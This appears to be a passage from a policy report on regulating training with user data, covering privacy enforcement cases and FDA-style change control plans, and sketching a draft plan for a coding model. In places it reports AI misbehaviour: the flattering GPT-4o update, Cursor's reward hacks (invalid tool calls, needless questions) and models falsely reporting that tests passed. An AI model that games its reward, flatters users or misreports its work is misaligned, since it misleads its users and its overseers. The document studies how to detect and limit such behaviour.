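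The investigators traced the training data to two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected people's conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021) gives the total as 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people. The commission also found that Iruda picked its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned developing new services, but the commission did not accept that users had agreed, by logging in, to the use of their messages to develop a chatbot.

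South Korea's privacy regulator found eight violations of the privacy statute by Scatter Lab, the developer of the chatbot Iruda, and imposed corrective orders and a fine and penalty totalling 103.3 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The total was about $93,000, or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. Scatter Lab promised to carry out the orders and to do more. In a statement quoted by Verdict, the regulator said the case restricted companies from using data collected for one service in another without explicit consent.

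Iruda's language prompted the investigation, but the penalties were for mishandling personal data. If all 600,000 people had agreed to the use of their messages, the main objection would have disappeared, even though Iruda could have learned to talk the same way.

In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model that calculated "non-sufficient funds" scores, because the data used to build it had been supplied without users' consent (PIPC 2025, the commission's own release).

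### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public, stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interests instead. If it chose legitimate interests, it had to give Italian users an easy way to object.

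OpenAI chose legitimate interests as its legal basis and reported on 28 April that it had met the requirements due by then. It also offered a form that let EU citizens refuse to have their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Within a month, one country's regulator had changed how OpenAI handled user data.

The investigation continued for another 18 months. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* lists what the regulator examined, including OpenAI's risk assessment, legitimate interests assessment and privacy policy. OpenAI told the regulator that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources, that it used conversations for fine-tuning, and that it instructed contractors to leave personal data out of the fine-tuning set. The published decision blacks out part of OpenAI's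 account of its post-training filters, so the regulator probably saw more than the public can.

The Garante's main finding on training was that OpenAI could not show that it had identified a lawful basis before it started. OpenAI said it had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 partly to collect feedback from a diverse group of users. It began documenting its legal basis on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft, which covered training on ChatGPT conversations, on 24 February, 86 days after the launch.

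The Garante also objected that the privacy policy, which listed purposes such as improving services and conducting research, did not make clear enough to users that their chats would train the model. OpenAI replied that a pop-up had warned users that its trainers might review conversations. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, because it considered that a continuing matter for Ireland.

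The Garante was concerned that ChatGPT could give children answers unsuited to their age, and in its defence OpenAI described its adversarial testing, output filters and measures against bias. A privacy investigation can therefore give a regulator information about safety. But the violation the Garante found on this point was the lack of age checks, and it made no finding about anything the model had learned from users' chats.

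In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Rome's civil court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 on a question of jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the EU's one-stop shop, a company whose only EU base is in one country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened formal proceedings but before it decided them.

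The court rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. It held that an unfinished case has to move to the new lead authority, and that jurisdiction can't depend on first settling whether a violation was continuing or complete. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as legal scholars cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* point out. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, described it as overturning the substance of the decision, which the full judgment doesn't support.

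The annulment removed the fine and the campaign but not the April 2023 measures, which the Garante had ordered in a separate decision. The court also noted that a national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, so another temporary ban remains possible.

### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has an outsized role because Meta, X and OpenAI all have their EU bases in Ireland. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the DPC asked it to. In spring 2025, Meta presented a revised plan that also covered conversations with its Meta AI chatbot.

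The DPC reviewed Meta's documents before training began. In a statement of 21 May 2025, it listed the resulting changes: clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on the training data and the model's output. It also required a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards worked. This is the closest of these cases to an advance review, though the DPC did not formally approve the plan. The safeguards concerned people's privacy, and the DPC did not report testing whether the new data would change how Meta's models treated their users.

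In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the country's High Court to restrict X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August that year, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

Most of this material is not deployment-derived, because people wrote the posts to one another, not to a model. But the same legal test applies to chatbot conversations, and the cases show that an authority can stop a company from using a particular batch of data.

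### Deleted models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general privacy law to enforce, so it relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices and on a law protecting children's data online.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop its face recognition technology. The settlement required it to delete the deactivated users' photos, the face data it had derived without users' express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Without the last requirement, the company could have deleted the photos and kept the product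 it had built from them.

In a 2023 case, the government alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, failed to fully honour parents' deletion requests, and used recordings to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and stop training its algorithms on data that people had asked it to delete. Unlike Everalbum, it did not have to destroy the models it had already trained.

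| Case | What the regulator examined | What followed | Finding about learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iruda, South Korea | Source of the messages; users' consent | 103.3 million won in penalties; corrective orders | None, although offensive language prompted the case |
| OpenAI, Italy | Legal assessments, notices, age checks, the data breach | Temporary ban; new notices and an opt-out; a €15 million fine, later annulled | None |
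| Meta, Ireland | Legal and risk assessments before training | A pause, then better notices, objection forms and filters | None |
| X, Ireland | Use of Europeans' posts to train Grok | A permanent commitment not to use one batch | None |
| Everalbum, US | Face recognition settings; kept photos | Deletion of photos, face data and models | None |
| Alexa, US | Kept recordings; deletion requests | $25 million; deletion; limits on future training | None |

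The FTC's powers also cover how a system behaves. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable testing. It said the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The complaint did not depend on training with customers' data, but the FTC could make a similar one against a developer that failed to test how users' ratings affected its chatbot, if the chatbot then harmed people.

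### Lawful data with a bad effect

Privacy regulators have strong powers over training on user data, and no other outside body has a comparable record of intervention. They have obtained internal assessments, stopped training before it began, and made companies destroy models. They have also forced developers to state a purpose for training and to let users opt out.

These powers depend on a breach of people's data rights, but a model can learn bad habits without one. The April 2025 GPT-4o update would have been just as flattering if everyone who rated the model's answers had given informed consent. If OpenAI had completed the same assessment before launch, the Garante would not have made its finding against the company, but the model would have been identical. A dataset with no personal data can also have harmful side effects, as when lists of numbers passed on a love of owls.

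Deletion, the main privacy remedy, has limits even when it covers models as well as data. An order to erase an older chatbot would leave its habits in any newer models trained on its answers, unless the regulator had a record of which models those were.

### Who is left after people opt out

Opt-outs also change whose behaviour a model learns from. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are cautious people who check its answers, and 30% of them approve of flattering replies, compared with 70% of the other users. If half of the cautious users and 5% of the others opt out, 860 users remain, and the share who approve of flattering replies rises from 62% to about 65%.

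| | Before opt-outs | After opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the training data | 1,000 | 860 |
| Share who are cautious | 20% | 12% |
| Approval of flattering replies | 62% | 65% |

Training would now reward flattery slightly more, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The link between caution about privacy and dislike of flattery is hypothetical, and the real effect could be smaller or go in the opposite direction. Requiring people to opt in would probably produce a smaller and even less typical group.

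Regulators' decisions can also change what data a model is trained on. X's commitment removed about twelve weeks of Europeans' posts from Grok's training data. A company needs valid parental consent to train a voice assistant on children's recordings. Without those recordings, the assistant may understand children less well, because they speak differently from adults.

The right to opt out is still justified, because it protects people who may have said very private things. A developer can correct some of the imbalance by giving more weight to under-represented groups. To do this, it needs to know roughly how many people in each group opted out, which it can learn from counts without reading their chats. The privacy cases did not require such counts, and a regulator checking only whether the opt-out worked would have no reason to ask for them.

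### Are privacy authorities the only outside reviewers?

Until recently, privacy regulators were almost the only authorities reviewing training on user data. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model directly, request access to its source code, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Using these powers and the developer's confidential documentation, the Office could connect a change in the training data with a change in the model's behaviour, which privacy authorities have not done. But the investigation reported so far concerns only developers' public summaries of their training data.

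Other outside reviewers see only part of the process. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute mainly test models' capabilities and safeguards. Auditors and invited assessors, such as OpenAI's, review only what the company's framework or agreement covers.

Courts can review both the training data and the model's behaviour, usually after the harm has occurred. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on users' public posts, and the court refused. The US states' lawsuits and subpoenas against OpenAI are broader because they concern manipulation and sycophancy. The subpoenaed documents could show who set the weight on thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 and what the testers had told them. No privacy regulator is known to have asked about either.

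## Could the change plans used for medical AI govern updates driven by usage?

No regulator in these privacy cases approved in advance how a model's behaviour could change as it learned from users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives this kind of approval for medical software through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits a plan with its device, specifying how the software may change after authorisation and which tests each new version must pass.

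### From locked software to pre-approved change

Most of the AI software FDA had authorised by 2019 was "locked", meaning that the same input always produced the same output and use did not change it. A manufacturer that retrained a locked model would probably have had to apply for authorisation again. That system doesn't suit software that learns from patients while doctors use it. FDA can't review every version of a device that changes each week, but if it reviews only the original, doctors may rely on software that no regulator has examined.

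FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested that a manufacturer define a "region of potential changes" around the original device and describe step by step how it would make those changes. For a change inside the region, the manufacturer would only have to keep a record. Some changes would be too large for any plan. For example, software that helps manage healing scars could not use its plan to start diagnosing melanoma, where a wrong answer is much more dangerous.

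Congress wrote change plans into law on 29 December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. FDA had already accepted such plans for some time, according to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed but nonbinding advice, which covers both software that updates itself and software that people retrain.

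FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a comparison by a liability insurer, still used the 2025 text as its reference point in September 2026. The main developments in 2026 were an international template for such plans and an FDA discussion paper on generative AI, which contains questions but no policy changes.

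### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the reason for each. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The protocol covers four subjects:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer handles its data and keeps the training and test sets apart. FDA wants test data that the model has never seen, generally from several sites that did not supply any training data.
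- **Retraining:** the methods for producing the new version.
- **Performance evaluation:** the tests, and the results that count as a pass. The manufacturer has to test the functions it meant to change and any others that the change might affect.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them, and how it monitors the device afterwards.

*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the international template from IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, calls for pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and for a mechanism that stops the release of any change that misses them. If a device doesn't work as the plan intended after release, US law lets FDA require the manufacturer to send out a notice. The plan's update procedures are the natural place to specify when the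 manufacturer must return to an earlier version.

IMDRF also wants the impact assessment to consider the changes individually and together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why, since each of its changes had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Many manufacturers get FDA clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, FDA requires them to compare theirs with the version from before those changes. This prevents a series of small declines from gradually lowering the standard for the next product.

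### Fibresolve's update

Fibresolve is software for non-invasively diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA approved a change plan as part of the original authorisation, and the manufacturer has since updated the diagnostic model under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the previous one in each subgroup of patients, meaning it could be worse by no more than a margin chosen beforehand.

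The fixed targets and the subgroup comparison catch different problems. Suppose the old version detects 82% of cases in both men and women, and the new one detects 90% in men and 74% in women. If men and women have equal numbers of cases, overall sensitivity stays at 82%, and only the subgroup comparison would show that women are worse off. The fixed targets catch a slow decline over several versions, even if no version falls below the previous one by more than the allowed margin.

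Fibresolve's manufacturer retrains it, tests it and then releases a new locked version, which doesn't learn while doctors use it. The case is therefore evidence that change plans work for occasional planned updates, but much weaker evidence that they would work for a model that changes several times a day.

### How common the plans are

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a change plan, and 15 of those 28 were radiology devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025.

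There is little published evidence on how good the plans are. Only 73 of the 168 public summaries gave patients' sex and only 26 gave their race or ethnicity, so an outsider often couldn't tell whether a manufacturer could run a subgroup comparison like Fibresolve's. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) noted that little was known even about how often manufacturers update their AI devices. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the guidance for not specifying how manufacturers should measure safety over time.

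### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

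*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) suggests that two articles may contradict each other, because Article 43 exempts systems that keep learning while Article 3 defines a modification by its effect on compliance. Most of this difficulty disappears because the exemption covers only changes fixed in advance, and Article 3 likewise counts a modification as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. A system loses the exemption if its learning changes it in ways the plan does not cover.

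The EU rule is weaker than the American one in that providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. A company that sells recruitment software could therefore write and approve the limits on its own updates.

These duties have not started yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Like the Act's rule on feedback loops, Article 43(4) will not apply to a general chatbot or coding assistant unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

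### A draft plan for a coding model

Cursor's Composer, which can receive a new version about every five hours, is a useful test of whether such a plan could work outside medicine. The draft plan below follows the medical structure, but all its entries and numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Edits and runs code in a project at the user's request |
| Permitted signals | Edits kept at the end of a session; results of tests the user runs; explicit complaints |
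| Permitted changes | New weights, from retraining with the approved reward code |
| Forbidden changes | New signals or reward weights; rewards for time spent or return visits; wider access to files, networks or passwords |
| Data rules | At most 1% of a batch from one user; every session gets a score, including those that end in errors; test projects never enter training |
| Release | 1% of users for one cycle, then everyone |
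| Rollback | If a version breaches a limit, return to the last fully reviewed version and stop training until the named approver signs |

The limits compare each candidate with that reviewed version, not just with the version before it:

| Behaviour | Reviewed version | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in unseen projects | 70% | At least 69% |
| Requests for an edit that lead to an edit | 80% | 77 to 83% |
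| Sessions with an invalid tool call | 2% | At most 2.5% |
| False reports that tests passed | 0.5% | At most 0.7% |
| Edits with a known type of security hole | 4% | At most 4.5% |

Both of the live reward hacks that Cursor reported would probably have breached these limits. One was making invalid tool calls, which have their own row in the table. The other was asking needless questions, which would have lowered the editing rate. If that rate fell by half a point per cycle, the seventh version would breach the limit after 35 hours.

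The impact assessment would have to address the main weakness of the permitted signals, which is that users can keep edits containing flaws they haven't noticed. To compensate, the developer could scan a sample of kept edits for security holes and check a month later how many of them users had to repair. The developer should leave both measures out of the reward.

The same separation should apply to any model that grades the tests. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating language models as judges. It proposes that when a judge selects an update to a medical device, the manufacturer should document an independent clinical evaluation of it. For a coding model, experienced programmers could review a sample of its work without knowing which version produced it.

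Testing this often is harder than writing the limits. One version every five hours means about 1,750 release tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is just over a limit, and every version that year were just over it, about 88 would pass. To keep the chance of even one such mistake in a year to 5%, the developer has to cut the chance per test to about 0.003%.

This takes a lot of data. Suppose a good candidate makes false reports in 0.5% of sessions, the limit is 0.7%, and the developer wants good candidates to pass 80% of the time. A single test at the 5% level needs about 9,700 sessions, and the stricter level needs about 39,000. If each session takes five minutes, the developer would have to run 3,250 at once to finish the larger test in an hour. A large company could do this for a few behaviours but probably not for hundreds.

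*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops statistical guarantees for a related problem, in which an AI analyst judges a series of studies while its decision procedure keeps changing. The analyst may also defer a study to a human expert. A release test could likewise refer close results to people, who would then see only the uncertain cases.

The plan would also slow some repairs. Cursor fixed both hacks by changing its reward code, which this draft forbids without approval. While engineers waited for approval, users would be back on the reviewed version and would lose any improvements made since. For medical devices, FDA suggested a "focused review" when a manufacturer needs to revise its plan for the same intended use. A coding model would need a fast equivalent, perhaps within a day, or engineers would face constant pressure to bypass the plan.

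### Where a general assistant differs from a medical device

A change plan depends on the device having a defined purpose. In its 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, FDA wanted plans to contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", according to the law firm King & Spalding. Fibresolve has one purpose, and its manufacturer could list the changes it wanted. When a chatbot learns from millions of conversations, nobody can give a short list of what will change. Its users also determine the stakes. The same weights produce the tenant's letter about her boiler and a reply to someone considering suicide, so a chatbot can go from a use as minor as scar care to one as serious as melanoma within one conversation, without any update.

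Medical tests also usually have a right answer. A patient has pulmonary fibrosis or doesn't, and doctors can establish which. For much of what people ask a chatbot, reasonable judges would disagree about the best reply. A coding model is in between, because software tests can show whether code runs but not whether it is well designed.

According to FDA, MedTech Dive reports, generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on which comments closed on 19 October 2026, therefore explores other methods. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), these include standard benchmarks covering ten areas and, where no single answer is correct, comparison with the consensus of a panel of clinicians. One benchmark would test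 whether a model resists reassuring patients too much, which is close to testing for flattery. The manufacturer would test a changed device against the same benchmarks as the original, possibly under a change plan.

If these methods work, they would make a general assistant easier to cover with a change plan. So far FDA has relied on devices having narrow purposes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the change plan the "standout" of the US system and states that FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that FDA cleared one from UpDoc in December 2025. Clinicians supervise that device, and a fixed protocol controls what happens behind its conversation with the patient.

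The largest difference is that FDA can keep a device off the market. A manufacturer has to write a plan that FDA will accept, and in most cases has to go back to FDA to revise it. Chatbot developers don't need anyone's permission to release a model. Under company frameworks and state laws, the developer mostly decides which changes trigger a review, and the EU's AI Office can restrict a model but doesn't license its updates. If OpenAI or Cursor adopted a change plan voluntarily, its own managers could loosen a limit on the day an update failed to meet it. Publishing the limits beforehand, or filing them with an outside assessor, would at least make such a change visible.

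### Limits on behaviour instead of a full plan

A developer could borrow only the limits from these plans and apply them regardless of what data caused the change. It might let mathematics and coding ability improve freely, let answer length vary within a range, and require a named person's approval before any increase in flattery, false claims or encouragement of emotional reliance. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, so OpenAI could, for example, require approval for any update that scored above 0.06.

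Limits of this kind suit a product with hundreds of millions of users better than a full plan, because the developer doesn't have to predict what the model will learn from the data. For medical AI, *Beyond P-Values* sensibly suggests reviewing stable systems less often and monitoring those near a safety threshold more closely. The developer needs absolute limits as well as relative ones, as Fibresolve's manufacturer had. A rule that only forbade increases would have allowed the flattery already present in GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025.

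Limits can't cover a behaviour that the developer doesn't test for, such as sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025. A partial remedy is to measure how different the new version is overall. The developer gives the same prompts to the reviewed version and the new one, then trains a program to guess which version wrote each reply. If the two are indistinguishable, the program will be right 50% of the time. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose answers drifted towards one style, guessing from style alone would be right about 55% of the time after the first round of retraining and 62% after the second. A threshold of 60% would therefore send the second version to a reviewer, even though nobody had thought to count styles. The threshold would also flag harmless changes, such as neater formatting, so it should start a review and not block the release automatically.
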